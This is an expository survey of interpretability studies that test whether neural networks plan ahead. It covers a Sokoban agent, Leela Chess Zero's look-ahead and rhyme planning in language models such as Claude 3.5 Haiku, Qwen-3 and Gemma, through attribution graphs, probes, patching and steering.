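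The agent also apparently prefers whichever route connects first or arrives with the stronger activation. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, and the game penalises every step, so an observer might reasonably label the agent's aim "reach the target in as few steps as possible". The researchers tested that label on a level with routes of 7 and 13 steps, starting the network with most of both paths already drawn. When two squares were left to fill in on each path, the agent chose the longer route. When three were left on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short route.

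### What the weights add, and what they leave out

The path channels are a more direct way to change the agent's behaviour than probes. Edits to the agent-movement channels had the intended effect in 53.2% of cases on the best-case measure, compared with 20.7% for probes. For boxes the improvement was small, from 82.5% to 86.3%, and the margins of error overlap. The researchers think probes do worse because they also put weight on channels that are merely correlated with the plan.

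Edits to channels that represent the agent's next action succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Because these channels directly determine the move, the high success rates show only that the researchers found the route from the plan to the output, not that the extracted plan is right.

Ablation gives a better idea of how much the plan matters. The researchers deleted what selected channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because deleting from more channels would be expected to do more damage, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and performance still fell by 41.3%. The stored plan is clearly important on these levels, but information outside it matters too.

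The researchers don't report what share of the agent's behaviour the diagram explains, and none of these numbers measures it. They couldn't label 21 channels. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent slightly can change its plan. A tree that ordered the boxes and gave a reason for the order would therefore go beyond the evidence.

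The evidence for links within a single route is stronger. The weights show how a path depends on boxes, targets and walls, and the edits to wall activations confirm part of this. The network also links the agent's movement to the box's. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, and one of the agent-movement channels copies the corresponding box channel shifted up by one square. So the network represents at least some of the agent's steps as a consequence of where the box has to go.

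The researchers also used their understanding of the weights to predict how to fix a failure. On boards larger than those used in training, activations faded before a path could reach its destination. When the researchers increased the weights that maintain and extend paths by 20%, the largest zigzag level the agent could solve grew from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. Larger increases could make the plan unstable. The fix is still a demanding test of the explanation, because the researchers chose it based on why the paths failed.

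They found similar channels and path-extending kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Most of these networks also had the same kind of competition between directions. The explanation is therefore less likely to be specific to one network, though all five had the same architecture and played the same game.

### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one, which is simpler than forming a full plan. The study dates from about the same time as the first Sokoban study by Taufeeque and colleagues.

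"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. The paper uses only the network that proposes moves, without the search program. This network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so it has separate activations for each square.

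In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers counted both players' turns, so the rook move is the third. They reasoned that if the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should contain important information about the rook move before White plays the knight.

They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker network could solve, since these might not require look-ahead, and puzzles that Leela got wrong, since it might not represent the right continuation for them.

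For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network, to avoid detecting simple rules that both networks used. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how this changed the log odds of the correct move:

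$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the move. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest reduction from patching any of the other squares in each puzzle, about 60 in all, averaged only 0.55.

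They found a likely route for this information in one attention head, L12H12. An attention head uses a number for each pair of squares to set how much information it copies from one to the other. Setting one of the 4,096 numbers to zero, the one for copying from the third move's destination to the first move's, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing all the other numbers together. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", though the network does this while choosing a single move.

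Other heads connected squares according to how particular pieces move. In puzzles longer than three moves, the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination square, aiming to prevent the network from using that move's consequences, such as a rook giving check. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

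A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This score applies only to the selected puzzles, which have one best continuation and which Leela solves, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues present their results as proof that learned look-ahead exists, and acknowledge that they don't explain the full algorithm or show that Leela compares different lines of play.

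### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh was near the limit, since a probe still did better on the trained network than on a random one but had low accuracy. Patching also showed effects from squares involved in these later moves.

The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured on the square where the first move had landed, as in the knight sacrifice, and the player's next move went elsewhere. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues had noticed that such captures made up 83% of their filtered set but only 47% of the original one. Their average result therefore gives too much weight to positions where this mechanism is strong.

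Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Patching the square for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the later moves of each line count for or against its first move. The test goes beyond the original study, which followed only one line, but it doesn't show that the network searches through a large tree.

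The opponent's replies are a particular problem for anyone drawing that tree, because a conventional game tree shows them in the same way as the player's own moves. Cruz could decode the replies with probes, but patching a separate square for the opponent's second or fourth move had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. The network might use this information in a way that the patches missed, but so far we have good evidence that the replies are decodable and much weaker evidence that they are causally used.

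Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. For example, it could have learned that a certain arrangement of a knight, a pawn and a rook makes h4 important. Patching h4 would then affect its choice even if it never represented the rook moving there after the pawn's capture. The attention heads and the consistent results across several move depths make this explanation less likely, but they don't rule out that the network has learned a large collection of such patterns.

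### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A look-ahead diagram could be correct and still fail to predict which move Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They read these earlier choices by switching off the contributions of all later layers and letting the output stage choose a move.

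They call these "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, using selection criteria based on those of Jenner and colleagues. They repeated the main look-ahead experiments on the forgotten ones. Patching the third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and the same number in L12H12 still mattered. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

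In most cases, then, the mechanism that Jenner and colleagues discovered seems to be working, but later layers shift the output to a different move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a general preference for safe moves, which is usually sensible but sometimes overrides the result of looking ahead.

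To test this, they steered the network to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

The steering results support their explanation, but steering may do more than recover answers the network had already found. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer. Making the network more aggressive probably helps on puzzles in general, since the winning move is often a sacrifice. The researchers don't identify the exact mechanism behind the preference for safety.

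It is also unclear how often look-ahead was responsible for the correct move at the intermediate layer. Removing the crucial number in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and that move was still the first choice just before the last layer. Look-ahead may still have mattered in the other puzzles, because other heads may carry the same information.

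Leela's network doesn't seem to have learned these errors from its training targets. It learns to match the results of the separate search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, its most visited move was correct in 99.4% of them. The puzzles were probably too unlike the positions the network had trained on.

This is a serious omission in a diagram of Leela's decisions. The branch leading to checkmate may be present in the network and even raise the probability of the right first move, but the diagram also needs to include whatever makes the network play safely. Without it, the diagram could pass tests of the look-ahead mechanism and still predict the wrong move.

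### Why boards make faithful diagrams easier

These networks are unusually convenient to study because their activations are laid out like the game board. In Sokoban, a researcher looking for the plan for a square can start with the activations at that square. In Leela, each square has its own token. This layout greatly reduces the number of places to look and makes it harder to find an impressive alignment just by trying thousands of candidates.

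The channels in the Sokoban network are often shifted relative to the board, so Taufeeque and colleagues tried 25 shifts for each channel and kept the best fit. This leaves some freedom in how the plan is read, but much less than training a complicated map that could compute the plan on its own.

The games also provide clear labels. Sokoban has four directions, and researchers can see where each box goes by letting the agent finish the level. Chess puzzles have a known best line. Researchers can generate thousands of positions, alter one piece or wall, and predict what should change. Because each kernel in the Sokoban network applies everywhere on the board, explaining a few weights can explain a path in many different levels.

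Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. also found evidence of plans in a ResNet, which lacks the DRC's memory from one move to the next. But the ResNet also processes the board as a grid, so we can't tell from these results how well the same methods would work on a network without that layout. A language model, for example, has no grid of squares to check, so researchers looking for a planned rhyme first have to find out where the model might represent it and in what form.

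## Feature graphs: tracing a planned word through a language model

Researchers can use an attribution graph to look for a planned rhyme without first guessing where the model stores it. The graph traces a word the model has just produced back through the activations that contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build these graphs. Their team at Anthropic used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in October 2024.

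### From activations to a diagram

The first step is to train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, whose units typically respond to many unrelated things. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, has far more units, the features, and its training penalises it for activating many of them at once. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

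$$a^{\ell} = f(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations, and $f$ sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ to bring $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the real MLP's output. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

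Even a substitute with no error could produce the right values through different steps than the original model. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about the steps if the original model really works through the chain.

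Next, the researchers run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever the substitute differs from the model, they add an error node that supplies the difference. The corrected substitute matches the model's output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. When someone used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

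The third step is to compute the edges. The researchers freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token position copies from the others, at their values in the original run. They also freeze the factors that rescale the activations. The direct effects on a feature then simply add up, and each edge equals the activation of the earlier feature times a fixed weight. With invented numbers:

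```
"rabbit" feature at the line break     +3.0
"starving" feature                     +1.2
error node                             +0.8
feature for plural nouns               −0.5

─────
input to the "say rabbit" feature       4.5
```

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The graph also leaves out suppressed features, which can matter as much as active ones.

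Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune those that contribute least to the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Pruning would be especially likely to remove a plan spread over many weak features.

Finally, people label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones into "supernodes", the boxes in the published diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues found that they made many labelling mistakes even with arithmetic features, whose correct meaning they could check. The groups also depend on human judgement. Twelve prompts all led Haiku to write "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so a box labelled "say during" would be the investigators' own category. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries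 to automate the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues had tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

### How much does a graph account for?

Researchers usually report two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features rather than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Suppose a path runs from the prompt through two features to the output, and 10% of the input at each of its three steps comes from error nodes. Completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

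One of the example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

These high scores compare features with error nodes inside the substitute, and they take the frozen attention patterns as given. They also count features that nobody has understood, so they don't mean that the graphs explain 80% or 95% of what the models write. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a stricter version that credits only features in a labelled group.

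A harder test is to run the substitute without error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model, on prompts where the model's first choice was correct but not overwhelmingly likely. The substitute's first choice for the next token matched the model's about half the time.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known use of these graphs to find a plan. The researchers asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

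They expected to find improvisation, with the model choosing a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. But the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these contributed to the final word:

```
line break:     rhymes with "it"  →  "rabbit", "habit"

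│

├─→  comparison features  →  "like"

│
end of line:                              └─→  say "rabbit"  →  "rabbit"
```

The branch to "like" comes from a second graph, which the researchers built for that word. This graph suggests that the planned word also affected the words leading up to it. In these experiments, forward planning means that "rabbit" at the line break causes the model to write "rabbit" later, and backward planning means that it also causes the model to write a line in which "rabbit" makes sense.

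The researchers tested both by editing Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model rewrote the line to end naturally in "habit". They also tried suppressing both candidates and injecting a "green" feature from another poem at different tokens, which changed the final word only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere should have little effect. Injecting "green" elsewhere also failed, which is more informative because it suggests that later parts of the model read a planned word from the line break.

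To test whether the result extended beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. If we cautiously treat each poem as one observation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 88%. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either the count included close synonyms or the list contains a mistake. The 70% also covers only injection. Injection shows that Haiku can write towards a word it is given, but suppression is better evidence about the model's own plan.

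Many of the new lines fit their new endings well. For instance, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model described a meadow's "verdant green". That line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the injected word apparently overrode the rhyme scheme.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They say the model may not always plan, or their transcoder may lack features for some of the words. More generally, their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper presents the successes, which they describe as existence proofs. The couplet is good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

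### What an edit says about an edge

The graph describes the substitute model, so researchers have to edit features in the original model to test whether it uses the same ones. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

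This supports a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and we can't tell from the swap how much each path contributed to the ordinary answer. Editing a node can confirm that it matters while barely testing the sizes of the edges around it.

The way researchers make the edits further limits what the edits can show. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of features at once, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They then checked whether the other features moved in the expected direction. They also held the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at their edited values, so any effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and put most weight on changes in the model's output.

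Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with ablations more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. When they made the same edits in the substitute and in the model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the changes point in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers. Short links are therefore more trustworthy than long chains, such as the path from a line break to the end of a line, which passes through many layers.

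In the couplet, suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which shows that the plan affected them, but not that the effect passed through the comparison features. Researchers could test this by suppressing "rabbit" while holding the comparison features at their normal level. If the diagram is right, the model should still mostly produce "like".

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

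Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran a test of this kind on a simpler sort of plan. They studied five Qwen-3 models, an open family from Alibaba, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to produce that word or concept later (forward planning).
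2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Being able to decode the later word isn't enough to establish either condition. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model has no need to plan. A model may also meet the first condition without meeting the second. After reading "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and that may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. But it would have written "is" first, whatever the capital was, so "Austin" did not affect the wording that led up to it.

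They therefore chose tasks in which a small word has to agree with a later one:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Planned word | Small word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | The job of a person in charge of financial records | accountant | an |
| is/are | How many of 5 dogs remain after 4 have gone | 1 | is |
| el/la | The Spanish name for the sea animal with eight tentacles | pulpo ("octopus") | el |

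On the first task, every model was good at producing "a", which is more common in English. The two smallest models never produced "an". The 14-billion-parameter model produced it in over 80% of the cases that required it, and the others were in between. Most models below 8 billion parameters had a similar problem with "is". They could work out how many dogs were left but did not always use that number to choose the verb, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

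The graphs contained features for planned words such as "accountant", even in some models that usually chose the wrong article. To check what these features did, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero where the model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing them made "an" less likely. Boosting them made it much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

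Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". The models probably produce "a" by default, and the planned noun is needed mainly to override that default. A diagram in which the noun determines the article would predict nearly every article the largest model produces, but it would describe the mechanism correctly mostly for the minority of nouns that take "an".

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature might directly raise the score of "an", perhaps because the two often occur together, without an intermediate step that selects the article. They boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects remained. The boost then did harm as often as it helped, so direct effects can't explain the result by themselves, and most of the effect must pass through other features. The graphs suggest that these are features for "say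 a" or "say an", but the test doesn't single them out because it froze all the other features at once.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing "an" is just writing its first part. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the edits also worked. Their reply is fair for the verb task, but it doesn't rule out this explanation for articles. The Spanish experiments were less successful. The planning features responded to the object's English name, which has no grammatical gender and so can't determine the choice between "el" and "la".

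### Rhymes that don't shape the line

Hanna and Ameisen then tested couplets, which require planning further ahead. They had another Qwen model write 985 first lines so that the test models could not have memorised them. The largest of the five models completed about 60% of the couplets with a true rhyme, and about 80% if matching vowels were enough.

Its graphs looked quite different from Haiku's. In one couplet, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and the model's second was "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Partway through the second line, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line, which brought the sound "-ayed" forward in time for the model to choose "laid". A graph with frozen attention can't show why the model attended to the first line, so the researchers had to test that step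 separately.

To test whether the rhyme sound worked as a plan, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original sound at the end of the first line and injected one from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels are counted. Hanna and Ameisen regard this as forward planning. It is a weak form, because the first line had just ended in "-ayed" and the model would probably represent that sound even if it were not planning the next line.

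To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each new line and compared what remained with the original line. The new wording didn't suit the new rhyme any better. With the new sound still injected, the model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version. Without the injection, it completed the new line with the old rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

This is evidence against strong backward planning, but the test might miss some planning of this kind. Haiku's features were for particular words, and a line can lead up to "rabbit" more easily than to the sound "-ayed", which is shared by words as different as "laid", "afraid" and "parade". A model might write towards one of these words without making the whole group more likely.

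Some features in the larger models did represent particular words. Hanna and Ameisen used them to steer the models' continuations of short stories, and sometimes got phrases that led up to the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". This happened more often in the larger models, but the effect depended on steering strength, and few couplets contained such features. Qwen-3 models of this size seem able to plan a short phrase, but rarely a whole line.

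### Improvisation in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Haiku's line. They then tested for planning with two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** a feature's direction strongly promotes a word that appears later in the output.
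- **Precursor influence:** subtracting that direction early on changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If a feature promotes the later word but matters only immediately before that word, it counts as improvisation.

A 100-token prompt would give some 42 million candidates to test, across 26 layers with about 16,000 features each. Nainani and colleagues narrow these down to a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 that can recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction for the next token. They then look for features that promote later words, group those that share a layer, position and target word into clusters of about 50, and steer each cluster as a unit.

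No features met both criteria at any point in Gemma's line. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Other features in the circuit responded to sounds such as "et" or to the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The researchers' working hypothesis is that the sounds and the theme combined at the end of the line to select "habit".

Of 60 short Python tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One of the planning tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The correct code contains `key=lambda x: x[1]`, and a feature promoting "1" was already active before the comma that precedes this expression. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the code failed.

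They left the other 36 tasks unclassified, some because they fell into a category called "can't say", which covers two situations. In one, the later word is already in the prompt, so a feature for it may only reflect what the model has read. In the other, steering reduces the output to nonsense, so the later word disappears along with everything else. In one case, the model wrote only "the" over and over. Excluding these cases is sensible, but it means 13 out of 24 is not an estimate of how often Gemma plans when it writes code.

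Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to have improved existing plans. Without it, Gemma solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for both the correct next part of a formula and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made the model produce the correct formula, which is good evidence that the two features were competing.

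### Could the tests miss a distributed plan?

The definition from Nainani and colleagues refers to single features, so it could easily miss a plan that several features share. Steering features in clusters mostly solves this problem within one layer and position, but not when the plan is spread over several layers or positions. Suppose a plan for "habit" adds 6 points to the score of the wording that suits it, 2 from each of three layers, and that wording is 3 points ahead of the next-best wording. Removing the cluster in any one layer leaves it 1 point ahead, so the text stays the same and the test finds no plan, even though removing all three clusters would change the text.

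Stronger steering can help, because subtracting more than a cluster's own contribution also counteracts the other layers. Nainani and colleagues try a range of strengths, but stronger steering is also more likely to produce nonsense, which would move the case from "improvisation" to "can't say" without revealing the plan.

The 60% threshold could also cause the researchers to miss a plan. They build the circuit from the features that most affect the next token, and stop when it recovers enough of the prediction. They could therefore leave out a plan made up of many small influences. Even if the circuit includes such a plan, the plan could fail the first criterion. Gemma's compulsion features, for instance, might have helped steer the line towards "habit" from the start, but they would not count as encoding the word unless they strongly promoted it.

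The criteria can also count a feature as a plan when it isn't one. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the method traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find", near the start of the prompt. Subtracting the feature there disrupted the formula. But the prompt apparently specified what to find only after that word, and the model's activations at a word can't depend on later words, so the feature can't have been a plan for the formula.

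Gemma probably improvised its rhyme, since the Qwen-3 models of similar size also showed little sign of planning whole lines. But the failure to find a plan in Gemma is much weaker evidence of improvisation than Haiku's rewritten couplet is of planning. A better test would suppress every feature for "habit" at the line break, in all layers at once, and see whether the line still led to that word. That test would still depend on the dictionary having the right features. *What's the plan?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing for planned rhymes without a dictionary.

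## Probing, patching and steering: different verdicts on the same rhyming task

Researchers without a dictionary of features can work with the whole list of activations at a token. They can read it with a probe, copy it from one prompt to another, or average it over many prompts to get a steering direction. Several recent studies applied these methods to rhyming poems. One concluded that every model it tested plans its rhymes, but another found a planned rhyme at the line break in only one of 14 models.

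### Steering at a single token

*What's the plan?* steered 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "light", and 105 first lines per group, written by Claude. For each pair of groups, the steering direction was the difference between a model's average activations at one token on 85 lines from each group. The researchers multiplied this direction by 1.5 and added it at the same token of a first line not used to compute it. The token was either the last word of the first line (the "rhyme word" from here on) or the line break after it. For each pair, they kept the layer and token that worked best.

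After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the first line.

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether a model could recover the rhyme from the words before it. They took finished couplets, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply that last word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, the model succeeded if it produced "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick", the end of the missing first line. All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led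 to theirs.

The researchers conclude that implicit planning, meaning planning in activations rather than in text, is universal and present even in models with 1 billion parameters, the smallest they tested, though it is weaker in small models. They found a similar effect when models answered questions. In all 23 models, steering from "heart" to "eye" before the answer also made the model more likely to write "an".

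The regeneration test is good evidence that a line's wording tends to suit its rhyme, but some of that fit could come from the poem's subject. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the next line may lead up to "light" whether or not the model planned it. The steered lines are partial evidence against this explanation, because the rest of the first line was still about its old subject. However, a steering direction averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may reflect some of their meaning as well as their sound.

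### Changing the cue or changing the plan

Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Steering at the rhyme word could predictably change a later word even if the rhyme word held no plan for it, although the researchers reason that this is impossible for any token. If we replaced "brick" with "pain" in the prompt, the model would write a line that rhymes with "pain", and the words before the rhyme might well lead up to it. That would not be evidence that the model had stored a plan at "brick". Steering at the rhyme word worked mostly in the lower layers, where the activations probably still represent the word itself, so it may amount to the same edit.

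The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have added any rhyme information found there.

### Reading the line break, then patching it

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately whether a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break and whether the model used that information. They studied 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters, six from the Qwen-3 family and four each from Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

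For the probes, Claude wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model was given the first lines and wrote its own second lines. A linear probe was trained on 1,000 of these completions to predict the model's final word from the activations at one token, then tested on the other 200. The final word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at the line break predicted it much better than guessing from word frequencies would, while probes predicting the word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than such guessing.

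They also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, and this gap grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen-3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear gap.

A probe could succeed without finding a plan. If the line break encodes the sound of "fright", the probe can learn that "night" is a likely ending, even if the model has not yet chosen one. Ma and Rui raise a related possibility, that the line break may attend to the word before it and passively pick up information that later computation doesn't use.

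They therefore turned to patching, using five pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token and one layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, sampled 20 completions, and counted those that rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

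Only Gemma-3-27B responded clearly to patches at the line break. Its share of completions with the new rhyme peaked at 0.63 in layer 33, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.78. In the other models, the effect was near zero. When Ma and Rui patched the line break in all layers at once, Gemma-3-27B switched rhyme 67% of the time, compared with 1% for Qwen-3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. When they patched the rhyme word in the same way, the models switched rhyme 85%, 76% and 75% of the time, respectively.

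Three smaller Qwen-3 models reached 7% at the line break, with intervals that exclude zero. One of them switched only 1% of the time when patched at the rhyme word itself, so rates this low probably reflect occasional chance rhymes. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat 20 completions of the same prompt as independent.

### How the rhyme moves in Gemma-3-27B

In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme, but patching the line break did not. Around layer 30, patching the line break began to have the larger effect. Ma and Rui call this a handoff and traced it to attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break.

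Suppose the heads copy the sound of "fright" to the line break in layers 28 and 30. A patch at the rhyme word before layer 28 changes what they copy, so the new sound reaches the rest of the line. After layer 30, the same patch is too late because the heads have already copied "fright". A patch at the line break before layer 28 doesn't stop the heads from copying "fright" there afterwards. After layer 30, it replaces the copy that later words rely on.

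To find the heads, Ma and Rui first patched them one at a time at the line break, but no single patch had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

Ma and Rui used a stricter test to isolate the path through these heads. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the rhyme word's activations replaced by those from "fear", and recorded what the five heads then sent to the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into a normal "fright" run. The rhyme changed in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best layer. Patching sets of five randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLPs.

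The 90% figure is rough, since its interval extends past 100%. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so it has few independent observations, and the rates at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs. The evidence for the handoff is stronger, because Ma and Rui found it again when they repeated the comparison with steering, using ten rhymes and many more prompts. The effect again moved to the line break around layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B but stayed at the rhyme word in Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

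Their score counts only the final rhyme, and the prompts already supplied the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The experiment is therefore strong evidence about where the model keeps the rhyme, but it doesn't test whether the rhyme affects the words before it.

### A spike just before the rhyme

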